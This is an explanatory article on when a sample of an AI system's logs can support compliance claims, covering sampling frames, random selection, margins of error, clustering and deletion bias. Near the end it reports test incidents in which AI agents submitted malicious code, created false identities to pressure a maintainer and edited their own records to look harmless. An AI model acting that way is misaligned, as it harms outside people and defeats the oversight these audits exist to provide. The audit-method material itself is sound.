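# When a sample of AI logs can show that a whole system complies

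## What is claimed when sampled logs are said to show that an AI system complies?

Log sampling means reading a small part of an AI system's records and drawing a conclusion about all of them. A log is a record that software writes automatically as it runs. A chatbot's log usually holds what the user typed, what the system answered, the time and the version of the model. The log of an AI agent, a system that acts through tools such as a web browser, also holds its actions. Busy systems produce more logs than anyone can read, so developers checking their own products, auditors, regulators and the two sides of a lawsuit read only some of the logs when they want to draw a conclusion about the whole operation.

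People who sample an AI system's logs often want to say that the system complies with a rule. This can mean at least four different things, and evidence that settles one of them can be useless for another.

### An invented example

Suppose an online pharmacy runs a support assistant that has 10 million conversations a month, most of them about late parcels and refunds. The company forbids the assistant from stating a dose of any medicine. If a customer asks for one, the assistant should refer them to a pharmacist. At the end of the month, a compliance team reads 3,000 conversations, or 0.03% of the total, finds no dose in any of them, and reports that the assistant complies.

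The population is everything the finding is about, here all 10 million conversations. *Sampling and weighting of the Austrian Psychiatric Prevalence Survey (APPS)* recounts that the survey statistician Leslie Kish required a population to be defined by content, units, extent and time. For the assistant, the content might be exchanges between customers and the assistant, the units whole conversations, the extent every language on both the website and the app, and the time September. Without the extent and time, nobody can tell whether the finding covers the Polish version, or the new model that the company installed in October.

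The sampling frame is the list the team draws its sample from. Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* illustrates the difference between frame and population with a *Literary Digest* magazine poll before the US presidential election of 1936. The population was the voters, and the frame was a list of 10 million names, mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. The pharmacy's frame is its table of stored conversations. If the company deletes some conversations at customers' request, or a crash loses an afternoon of them, the frame leaves out part of the population, and the missing part is called the coverage gap.

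The sampling unit is the item the team draws and judges. The team chose conversations, but it could have chosen single replies or customers, and the choice changes the figures. A customer who gets the system to state a dose in fifty separate conversations counts fifty times if the unit is the conversation, but only once if it is the customer.

The monitor that judges the logs may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a language model. It produces monitoring records, such as a score, a flag or a reviewer's note. These are easy to confuse with the logs, which contain the replies in which the assistant did or did not state a dose. A monitoring record contains an opinion about a reply, so an auditor who receives only 3,000 entries marked "no breach" cannot see what the assistant wrote.

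Prevalence is the share of units in the population that break the rule. If 2,000 of the 10 million conversations state a dose, prevalence is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The team doesn't know this number and is reading conversations to learn about it.

### Four claims

| Claim | Worded for the pharmacy's assistant | What it takes to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | At least one conversation in September stated a dose | One genuine record and a correct reading of it |
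| Rate | About 0.2% of conversations stated a dose | A random sample, with a margin of error |
| Limit | Fewer than 0.1% of conversations stated a dose | A random sample whose whole margin of error lies under the limit |
| Never | No conversation stated a dose | Every conversation and a correct reading of each |

How the record was found doesn't affect the breach claim. A customer may have complained, a journalist may have persistently provoked the assistant, or someone may have searched the logs for "mg". People can still dispute whether the record is authentic and whether repeating the text of a package leaflet counts as stating a dose, but those disputes concern a single conversation that they can read.

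Estimating a rate takes much more than proving a breach. If the team had found doses in six of its 3,000 conversations, the rate in the sample would be 0.2%. Applying that rate to the whole month gives about 20,000 conversations, only six of which anyone has seen. This is extrapolation, and whether it is valid depends on how the team found the six. Six conversations from a folder of complaints would prove a breach just as well as six from a random draw, but they couldn't be used to estimate the rate.

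In US litigation, sampling can serve both purposes. The dictionary of the Society of American Archivists cites guidance from the Sedona Conference, a US legal research institute, which describes sampling as testing a large volume of electronic information for the "existence or frequency" of relevant material. Existence corresponds to the breach claim and frequency to the rate claim, but neither claim is by itself a finding of compliance.

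A claim that the rate is below a limit comes closer to a claim of compliance, but someone first has to set the limit. If the limit is 0.1%, the assistant could state a dose in nearly 10,000 conversations a month and still pass. A sample rate below the limit also isn't enough to show that the month's true rate is below it. Two doses in 3,000 conversations is a rate of 0.07%, but if the true rate were exactly 0.1%, about four in ten samples of that size would contain two or fewer. The team needs an upper confidence bound that is below 0.1%. This bound is calculated so that, over repeated samples, it is at or above the true rate a stated share of the time.

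No sample can establish that the assistant never states a dose. The team's clean result leaves 9,997,000 conversations unread, and if the assistant had stated a dose in 2,000 of the month's conversations, a random sample of 3,000 would miss all of them about 55% of the time. Reading more would improve the odds of finding one, but any conversation left unread could still contain a dose. Even a complete reading would cover only the conversations in the frame, and only those from September. The company might have a better argument from the system's design, for instance that a filter deletes every number from the assistant's replies before the customer sees them. Engineers would have to test the software to check that argument.

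The two sides of a dispute do not face equal tasks, because a single record can prove that a violation occurred but no single record can prove that none did. The pharmacy's rule is absolute, so its team would have to establish the never claim to show literal compliance, and 3,000 conversations could support at most a limit claim. People accept less than certainty elsewhere, and for many rules a low enough limit seems as good as zero. But someone has to decide what rate is low enough, and statistics can't settle that. The case for accepting a low limit is also much weaker where one violation does serious harm.

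Critics can also overreach. Someone who has one bad conversation with an assistant and announces that it "gives out doses" is usually making a claim about the rate of breaches, with evidence of only one.

### What "representative" can mean

If challenged, the team will probably say that its sample was representative. In four papers from 1979 and 1980, the American statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued how newspapers, scientists and statisticians used this word. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009) counted nine meanings in those papers, in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) covers the main ones, with examples from machine learning.

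Sometimes "representative" is only praise, with no reasoning behind it, and adds nothing to a team's report. For example, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found that the documentation for a 2021 dataset of questions drawn from long Wikipedia passages calls the dataset "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

A representative sample can also mean a miniature of the population, in which every group has the same share as in the whole. The pharmacy could check that its 3,000 conversations match the month's traffic by language, hour and product. It could not check the match on stated doses, because that share is what it set out to learn. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) makes the general point that nobody can demonstrate that a sample mirrors a population whose distribution is unknown. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics,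 Politics, and Machine Learning*, explain that no sample can match the population on every variable at once, since it would also have to match every combination of variables. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard observe that it is easier to dismiss a sample as unrepresentative than to prove that it is representative. For example, mismatches in geography, gender and race or ethnicity were enough for researchers to conclude that Twitter users did not mirror the US population.

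In a third usage, the sample consists of typical cases. *The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009) reports that investigators in the later nineteenth century studied only typical people and avoided extreme ones, on the theory that they could learn what they needed from the average man. This is about the worst choice for a compliance finding, because the typical conversation concerns a late parcel and any doses will appear in the unusual ones.

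Coverage means that the sample includes at least some units of every relevant kind, in any proportion. The team might sort the traffic into 30 topics and read 100 conversations from each. This is a sensible way to look for breaches because it ensures that the team reads some conversations about medicines. But the raw percentage would be misleading. If medicine questions make up 1% of the traffic and one thirtieth of the sample, and all the doses occur there, the sample's rate will be more than three times the true rate. The team can correct this by weighting each topic by its share of the traffic, provided that it knows those shares and drew at random within each topic.

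The remaining meaning is the absence of selective forces, so that neither the features of a conversation nor anyone's preference influences whether it enters the sample. Schouten and colleagues link this meaning to probability sampling, in which every unit in the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection, though the chances need not be equal.

Rate and limit claims need this last meaning, in a strict form that goes back to Jerzy Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). His definition, which Zhao's *Sample representation in the social sciences* (2020) quotes at length, applies to the sampling method. A method is representative if, whatever the population is like, the statistician can use it to compute an interval for the unknown figure from any possible sample, and these intervals are wrong no more often than a limit fixed in advance. Chasalow and Levy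 point out how much this shifts attention from the sample to the method used to draw it. How the pharmacy's team drew the 3,000 conversations therefore matters more than whether those conversations look like the traffic.

Zhao herself defends a rival view, on which a sample is representative if it is balanced on the relevant features, however the researcher obtained it. Her argument has force because a random draw can be unbalanced by chance, and survey researchers already correct for this. In one large US survey of mental illness, 47.5% of the sample were men, compared with 49.1% of the population, so the researchers gave the men's answers more weight. In the social sciences, where people refuse to take part and budgets are limited, an imperfect sample may be all there is. But a company can easily draw a random sample from its own stored conversations, without anyone refusing to take part.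 Balancing a sample also requires knowing which features are associated with breaches, which is roughly what the team is trying to find out. And because the company has an interest in the answer, a procedure that leaves it no discretion is better than one that relies on its judgement.

Kish thought it easier to avoid the word "representative" altogether. A workable compromise is to call a sample representative only when its results on the question at hand hold for the population, within a stated error. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* objects to a similar definition from epidemiology because it gives the goal without a way to check that a sample has reached it.

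### Five conditions

For AI logs, checking comes down to five conditions.

- Someone selected the records at random. A few drops of blood are enough for a laboratory, Cochran, in *Sampling Techniques Introduction*, remarks, because everyone assumes that blood is well mixed. Conversations are not. Questions about medicines may bunch at night or in the flu season, so the first 3,000 conversations of the month are a poor substitute for a random 3,000.
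- The records are complete. *Literary Digest* received 2.4 million replies and gave Roosevelt 43% of the vote; by Zhao's figures he got 62%. Historians disagree on whether the list of names or the people who never answered did more of the damage, but sheer volume did not help. As *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) has it, no sample size overcomes a biased frame. More data can even make things worse. A Dutch survey in Schouten and colleagues raised its response rate from 47.2% to 59.7%, and its estimate of the share of people with a parent born abroad slid from 12.9% to 12.5%, when the figure for the full sample was 15.0%.
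- The logs come from the conditions that the finding is about. If the pharmacy replaced its model on 20 September, conversations from the first half of the month describe a system that no longer runs.
- The monitor is reliable. One that wrongly flags a single harmless conversation in 500 will produce about six flags in 3,000, even if the assistant never states a dose. One that overlooks doses will produce a clean sample from a bad month.
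- There is enough data for the rate in question. At one breach in 100 conversations, the team should expect about 30 in its sample. At one in a million, only about one such sample in 330 would contain any.

A sample can meet these conditions for one question but not for another. *On the role of data, statistics and decisions in a pandemic* requires a separate assessment for each quantity of interest. If one conversation in 1,000 is in Welsh, the pharmacy's sample contains about three Welsh conversations, so a finding that the assistant complies "in all languages" is based on only about three conversations for Welsh.

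## How does random selection let a sample speak for all the records?

The pharmacy's team can use a random sample of 3,000 conversations to draw conclusions about the 9,997,000 it didn't read because it knows each conversation's chance of being selected. Once September is over, the set of conversations that contain a dose is fixed, even though nobody knows which ones they are, so the only randomness is in which 3,000 the computer picks. Statisticians call reasoning from this random selection "design-based inference", and its theory goes back to Neyman's 1934 paper.

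*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) breaks the reasoning into three steps. The analyst first describes the population, here a list of 10 million ones and zeros in which a one marks a stated dose. She then describes how the sample is drawn, for example with every possible set of 3,000 conversations equally likely. Finally, she works out how an estimate would vary across all the samples the draw could produce. Some samples have a higher rate of stated doses than the full list and some have a lower one, but the average of their rates equals the true rate.

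This holds however the assistant behaves. It may state doses only at night, only in Polish or only to one persistent customer, and it may have become worse after an update. None of this shifts the average, because the computer picks conversations without regard to their content. So the team can work without a theory of how language models fail, and no good one exists. But the draw must be truly random, from a list that nobody has filtered first.

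### Giving each record its weight

The chances of selection don't have to be equal, as long as the team knows them. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the general estimate of a total:

Estimated number of breaches = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over the records in the sample. For each one, yᵢ is 1 if the record breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and πᵢ is the record's chance of entering the sample. In a simple random sample of 3,000 from 10 million, every πᵢ is 0.0003, so each breach in the sample counts as about 3,333. If the team finds 30 breaches, it estimates 100,000 in the month.

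Dividing by the chance of selection makes the estimated number of breaches right on average, because each breach then adds an average of one to the estimate. For example, a breach with one chance in 50 of selection adds 50 to the estimate in one draw out of 50 and nothing in the other 49.

The argument fails if some records had no chance of selection, because no weight can make up for records that never appear in the sample. It also fails if the chances are unknown, as with conversations in a complaints folder. If a company controls the chances, it can read more of the suspicious records without biasing the result. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) does this by using a classifier to guide random sampling of platform content.

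### Hand-picked records and statistical models

Statisticians once regarded careful hand-picking as a respectable alternative to a random draw. Neyman describes how two Italian statisticians, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani, tried it on Italy's 1921 census. Officials were about to destroy the original sheets and wanted to keep about 15% of them for later research. Gini and Galvani chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics would match those of Italy as a whole. Those averages agreed well enough, but others often didn't, and the spread of values around the averages agreed even less, even for the characteristics they had matched.

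Their estimates depended on the assumption that the figure they wanted rose or fell in a straight line with the characteristics they had matched. Neyman plotted income against the birth rate across the Italian districts and found that the relationship was far from a straight line. He accepted that a hand-picked sample might give perfect results, but thought this would be due to intuition and luck. An auditor who picks 3,000 conversations to match the month's mix of languages and lengths makes a similar assumption that doses vary with language and length in some known way.

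In a statistical model, such assumptions are explicit. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) explains that in model-based inference, the randomness comes from an imagined larger population or from an error term in an equation, not from the draw. An analyst might suppose that the chance of a dose rises smoothly with the length of the conversation, fit a curve to the records at hand and use it to predict the others. For a plain random sample, *Unifying design-based and model-based sampling theory* (2024) derives the same estimate and interval from the design-based and model-based approaches.

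The approaches give different results when the estimate depends more on the model. Rao (2011), in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*, reports a well-known example by Hansen, Madow and Tepping, in which the analyst's model was slightly wrong. With samples of 100, intervals that relied on the model should have contained the true value 95% of the time but did so only about 70% of the time. Intervals that used a model to make the estimate more precise, but relied on the random draw for their validity, contained it 94.4% of the time. Rao adds that routine checks may not reveal model errors large enough to cause this problem.

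Rao points out that survey statisticians still need models to handle missing records and measurement errors, whichever approach they take, and that models help when a group has only a few sampled records, like the pharmacy's three Welsh conversations. A forecast for October also has to assume that October will resemble September, since no October conversation could have been selected. But random selection is a better basis for estimating the rate in a month of stored logs, because a regulator can accept the estimate without accepting the company's view of its own product.

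### The margin of error

Being right on average is little comfort to a team that has only one sample. It also needs to know how far a single sample is likely to stray. For a proportion p in a simple random sample of n records, the usual 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next. With 30 breaches in 3,000 conversations, p is 0.01 and the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/3,000), or about 0.0018. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.36 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0.64% to 1.36%, or from about 64,000 to 136,000 conversations in the month.

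The 95% is how often the procedure produces an interval that contains the true rate, as in Neyman's definition of a representative method. Nobody can tell from the interval alone whether this month's is one of the five in 100 that miss it.

The formula is an approximation that works badly when there are few breaches. With two breaches in 3,000, it gives a lower limit below zero, and with none it gives an interval of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this formula for small tests of language models and compares it with other methods, including the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact probability of each possible count. For two breaches in 3,000, Clopper–Pearson gives about 0.008% to 0.24%. For 30 breaches, it gives 0.68% to 1.42%, close to the simple formula's result. Even with 30 breaches, the margin is more than a third of the rate, and rarer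 breaches need larger samples to reach that relative precision.

### Why 0.03% of the records can be enough

People often object that 3,000 conversations out of 10 million is far too small a share to prove anything. But the size of the population doesn't appear in the formula above. It enters only through the finite-population correction, which multiplies the standard error by:

√((N − n)/(N − 1))

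Here N is the number of records in the population. The correction reflects the fact that the team has already read part of the population and needs to estimate only the rest. If it reads everything, n equals N and the sampling error disappears. If it reads a tiny share, the correction is so close to 1 that it makes no practical difference. With 3,000 conversations read and a breach rate of 1%, the margins are:

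| Conversations in the month | Share read | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | ±0.30 points |
| 100,000 | 3% | ±0.35 points |
| 10 million | 0.03% | ±0.36 points |
| 1 billion | 0.0003% | ±0.36 points |

Reading a fixed percentage of records is a poor rule for the same reason. If a small pharmacy with 100,000 conversations also read 0.03% of them, it would read only 30, and the same formula would give a margin of about 3.6 points, ten times as wide. To halve its margin, a team has to read four times as many records, however many it has in total.

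It usually makes more sense to ask how many breaches the team expected to find in the sample, and how the team drew it, than to object that it covers a small share of the records.

### Drawing within groups

A simple random sample leaves it to chance how many records come from each product, language or model version. In stratified sampling the team divides the records into such groups, called strata, and draws at random within each. Neyman concluded that this was the only method he could recommend for general use. Suppose that the pharmacy changed its model during September and has divided the month into three strata, with 1,000 conversations read from each:

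| Stratum | Conversations | Doses found in 1,000 | Weight of each | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, old model | 6 million | 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| English, new model | 3 million | 15 | 3,000 | 45,000 |
| Polish | 1 million | 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 |

The Horvitz–Thompson weights give an estimate of 87,000 doses, or 0.87% of conversations. Without the weights, 47 doses in 3,000 conversations would give 1.57%, nearly twice as much.

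Much of the benefit is greater precision in the separate results. The Polish rate is 3%, give or take 1.1 points. A simple random sample would have included only about 300 Polish conversations, giving a margin of about 1.9 points. The overall margin improves less, from 0.33 points to 0.30. If the team had split its 3,000 conversations in proportion to traffic, the overall margin would hardly have improved.

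Neyman showed that the overall margin is smallest when the number of records read from each stratum is proportional to the stratum's size multiplied by its standard deviation, a measure of how much its records differ. Here that means reading about 1,000, 1,360 and 640 conversations, which gives a margin of 0.29 points. To work out this split, though, the team would need to know the rates before it drew the sample. In a survey of Polish workers that Neyman advised on, researchers first drew a small preliminary sample to measure the variation. He also warned that a bad guess at the variation can make the estimate less precise than a proportional split would. A bad guess does not bias the estimate, provided that the team draws at random in every stratum and uses the right weights.

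### When one user supplies many records

Records often come in groups. A company may store its logs by customer, or a reviewer may need all of a customer's conversations to understand any of them, so the team draws customers at random and reads everything they wrote. For Neyman's Polish survey, the census office kept its forms in 123,383 bundles, one for each small district. The researchers likewise drew whole bundles, 1,621 of them, because picking individual people would have been impractical.

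The trouble is that conversations with the same customer resemble each other. Someone who got a dose out of the assistant on Monday may well try the same wording on Tuesday, so the second conversation adds less information than a stranger's would. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which comes from Kish. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance, the square of the standard error:

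Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of records from each customer, and the correlation ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between customers. If customers don't differ in how often they receive doses, ρ is 0 and clustering doesn't reduce the sample's precision. If each customer's conversations are all alike, ρ is 1 and reading more than one per customer adds no information.

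If a sample has 500 users with 10 conversations each and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 5,000 records then give about as much precision as 5,000/2.8, or about 1,800, independent records, which is the effective sample size. At a breach rate of 1%, the margin of error grows from 0.28 to 0.46 percentage points.

Reading more conversations from the same users soon stops helping. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that the effective sample size from one cluster cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a ρ of 0.2, even thousands of conversations from one user count as at most five independent ones. Neyman advised drawing many small units rather than a few large ones, and compared this to spreading £100 over a hundred games rather than betting it all on one.

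The example also assumes that every user is equally active. Kish considered the average number of records per cluster a reasonable approximation of m when clusters differ in size, but a few heavy users can make it badly misleading. Suppose 450 of the 500 users had one conversation each and the other 50 had 91 each. The average user still has 10 records, but the average record now comes from a user with about 83, so the design effect is about 17 and the effective sample size falls below 300.

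Nobody can look up ρ for a new system, and published values vary widely. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 among repeated attempts by a model at the same coding task. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on exam questions grouped by subject and found a median correlation of only 0.001. But each subject had about 859 questions, so even that correlation gave a design effect of nearly 2.

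Repeat users can make an estimate much less certain than the number of conversations suggests. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public chat logs to estimate whether people stop chatting after a model refuses a request. In the largest set, 92.9% of 36,410 conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. Allowing for repeat users made one model's standard error 6.55 times as large, which corresponds to a design effect of about 43. Kireyev was estimating the effect of a refusal rather than a breach rate, so these figures don't transfer directly to compliance, but an analyst who treats each conversation as independent risks understating the uncertainty in the same way. Kireyev could not make this correction for LMSYS-Chat-1M, another dataset in the study, because it contains no user identifiers. An auditor whose logs lack them has the same problem.

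The correction becomes unreliable when there are few clusters because, according to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), the usual clustered standard errors are then too small. A company that reads 5,000 conversations from six business clients has very little evidence about its other clients.

If the team drew individual conversations at random from all 10 million, the ordinary interval for September's rate is valid without a design-effect correction, even if some customers appear several times. The similarity between a customer's conversations is part of the fixed population and did not affect which conversations were drawn. The team needs the correction when it draws whole users or runs, or when it wants to generalise to users who aren't in the logs.

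### Replies, conversations, users and runs

The choice of unit also changes the breach rate. Suppose 1,000 customers have 10,000 conversations containing 50,000 replies, and the assistant states a dose in 40 replies, spread over 20 conversations with five customers. The pharmacy can truthfully report breaches in 0.08% of replies, in 0.2% of conversations or for 0.5% of customers.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These rates describe the users rather than the chatbot's mistakes, but a breach rate would also depend on whether it was measured per user or per message.

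For agents, the gap can be much wider. If an agent breaks a rule in one action out of 1,000 and each run has 200 actions, about 18% of runs contain a breach, assuming breaches are independent. If breaches cluster in the same runs, the share is lower.

If a report mixes units, readers may be unable to work out the rate they care about. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the documentation for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found a response worse than a fixed refusal for four of them (1.2%). But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Kaur argues that the rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses.

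The right unit to count depends on the rule. The pharmacy's rule concerns statements, so counting replies makes sense, though a regulator who wanted to know how many people were exposed would count customers. Compliance with other rules can't be judged one reply at a time. OpenAI notes that signs of risk may be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A monitor that sees only single replies could pass every reply in such a conversation.

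A team also can't sample one unit, such as conversations, and report on another, such as customers, without adjustment. In a random sample of conversations, a customer who had 50 of them is about 50 times as likely to appear as a customer who had one. The team can correct for this with weights if the logs show how many conversations each customer had. But to find out whether a customer ever received a dose, it must read all of that customer's conversations, not just the sampled one.

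## Which parts of an operation can a sample of its logs miss?

The pharmacy team's result covers only the sampling frame, however carefully the team draws its 3,000 conversations. If the conversations in the coverage gap broke the rule more or less often than the others, the result will be wrong by an amount the margin of error doesn't include. The large AI developers' published terms, described here as of November 2026, show how many kinds of conversation can be missing from the frame.

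### What developers keep

Users can remove their own conversations. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has already removed identifying details from the chat or must keep it for security or legal reasons. OpenAI may also keep temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also gives 30 days for erasing deleted chats with its chatbot, Claude.

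The pharmacy's assistant would probably reach its model through an API, the interface that lets one company's software call another's. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same period for API inputs and outputs. An auditor who arrives in January to check September's traffic will therefore find little of it at either developer. The pharmacy may have kept its own copy, which would be enough for a finding about the pharmacy but not about everyone who uses the model.

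Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer stores none of their content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and describes planned automated checks that can cover more than one. The customer either stores the content or holds the keys to it. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, not the log behind it, unless the customer chooses to share more.

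Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable models, although eligible customers can still get zero retention for internal applications during a transition period. Each customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can choose how long its chats are kept, with a minimum of 30 days. A sample drawn in December from September's chats would miss the customers who chose the minimum.

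Missing records can also make a system look worse than it is. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation as violating its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the conversation for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Once it has deleted the ordinary API traffic from September, flagged conversations may be most of what is left from that month. A random sample of those conversations would wrongly suggest that nearly everyone misuses Claude.

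Other events never reach the log. An agent may act through outside services, and OpenAI warns that those services' own retention policies govern any data sent to them. The developer's log might contain an agent's request to a booking site but no record of what the site did with it. Crashes lose records, and an agent with enough access can change them. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and, when somebody challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An investigator who relied on the project's public page might have seen only the edited version.

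A company can often count the conversations missing from its log, even if it can't read them. OpenAI distinguishes customers' content from "system data", which includes usage statistics and billing information. If such records show 10 million conversations in a month and the log holds 9.5 million, 5% are missing. The count doesn't show how many of the missing conversations broke a rule.

### What selective deletion does to the rate

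Suppose the assistant stated a dose in 1% of September's 10 million conversations. Suppose also that customers later deleted half of the conversations that included a dose, perhaps because they concerned an illness, but only 5% of the others.

| | Took place | Deleted | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose stated | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| No dose stated | 9,900,000 | 495,000 | 9,405,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 545,000 | 9,455,000 |
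| Breach rate | 1% | 9.2% | 0.53% |

Even if the team read every retained conversation correctly, it would report 0.53%, about half the true rate. The team could not detect the error from those logs. If it knew only that 545,000 conversations were missing, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5%, if none of them stated a dose, to 5.95%, if all of them did.

Real users may delete much less selectively than this. Whether deleted ChatGPT conversations differ from retained ones has come up in US litigation. The surest way to avoid the problem is to draw the random sample as conversations take place, before anyone can delete them, if the company's privacy terms allow it.

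### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact expression for this kind of error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the difference between the average of the recorded units and the average of the whole population as a product of three factors:

Error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The correlation ρ measures data quality. It is the correlation between two columns of ones and zeros in a hypothetical table with a row for every conversation. One column would show whether the company has the conversation, and the other would show whether the conversation breaches the rule by stating a dose. ρ is zero if the company is as likely to have the conversations that breach the rule as the ones that don't. In the pharmacy's case ρ is −0.197, which is negative because the company is less likely to have the conversations that breach the rule.

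The middle factor depends on f, the recorded share of the population. If the company has records of the whole population, f is 1 and the factor is zero, so there is no error. As f approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Here f is 0.9455 and the factor is 0.240.

σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and it reflects how hard the problem is. If all conversations were alike, σ would be zero and reading one would be enough. For a breach rate of 1% it is √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.0995.

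Multiplying the three gives −0.0047, or −0.47 percentage points, which is the gap between 0.53% and 1%.

The identity holds regardless of why people delete things, because it only rearranges the definition of the error. The recorded average minus the true average equals the covariance of the two columns divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the "recorded" column is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f)/f). The identity assumes the recorded values are correct, so Meng sets aside errors in the answers, which for AI logs would be the monitor's mistakes.

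If the team draws at random from the retained logs, the error stays the same on average however many it reads, even though f appears in the formula. In the table below, f is the share of all 10 million conversations that the team has read, and ρ is the average correlation between being read and stating a dose.

| Retained conversations read | ρ | √((1 − f)/f) | Average error | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
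| 3,000 | −0.0008 | 57.7 | −0.47 points | ±0.26 points |
| 100,000 | −0.0048 | 9.95 | −0.47 points | ±0.04 points |
| 9,455,000 | −0.197 | 0.240 | −0.47 points | none |

As the team reads more logs, the quantity factor falls and ρ moves away from zero in proportion, so their product doesn't change. Reading more only narrows the margin of error around the wrong figure. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

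A biased dataset also has an effective sample size, which is the size of the random sample that would give the same average squared error. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives it as approximately f/((1 − f)ρ²). For the pharmacy this is about 446, so the 9,455,000 retained conversations give an estimate no more accurate than 446 conversations drawn at random from the full 10 million. That estimate would be poor, because a random sample of 446 would contain only four or five breaches.

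Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. A large election study suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for whether people said they would vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) applies the same identity to large surveys that overestimated the share of Americans who were vaccinated.

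Population size barely affects the precision of a random sample, but it matters a good deal when selection isn't random. In a population of N conversations, random selection keeps ρ, the correlation between whether a conversation is sampled and the value being measured, at around 1/√N in size, or about 0.0003 for 10 million conversations. If ρ instead stays at −0.005 as the population grows, the error is about 16 times the usual standard error for 10 million conversations and 158 times for a billion. Meng found this pattern in the election data, where actual results fell further outside the usual confidence intervals in states with more voters.

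The team can't calculate ρ from its retained logs alone, because the calculation also needs the deleted ones. It can still use the identity to work out how strong the selection would have to be to overturn a finding. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes data quality as the only one of the three factors that an analyst controls. A company that runs its own logging can also decide how much to keep.

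### A different month or a different model

Even complete logs from September may be a poor guide to October, because what people ask the assistant and how it responds can both change. Engineers call such changes drift.

Software reliability testing deals with the first of these through an operational profile, which lists the kinds of task a program performs in real use and the share of each. If testers draw their test cases in those proportions, the failure rate in testing can estimate the failure rate in use. The overall rate is the average of the failure rates for each kind of task, weighted by the task's share.

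Suppose that 1% of the pharmacy's conversations concern medicines, and that the assistant states a dose in 5% of those and in no others, so its overall breach rate is 0.05%. In the flu season, the share of medicine questions rises to 4% and the breach rate rises to 0.2%, although the assistant behaves the same way. A test set in which half the questions concern medicines would give a breach rate of 2.5%, which is higher than the rate customers experience in either season.

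Reweighting corrects for the change if the team knows the new profile and the rate within each kind of conversation has stayed the same. Reweighting fails if customers start sharing a form of words that gets round the assistant's instructions, or if the company replaces the model. Anthropic designated Claude Fable 5 as a covered model on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 31 August and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. For any customer who had upgraded each time, a July sample of conversations with Fable 5 was two versions out of date by mid-November. Logs should record the model version and the instructions and filters around it, because otherwise nobody can tell which system produced a breach.

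### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, AISI set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, running it 122 times with seven models. To find out what the models could do, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off their cyber classifiers, the filters that developers use to block help with hacking. The investigators counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a project and created several false identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

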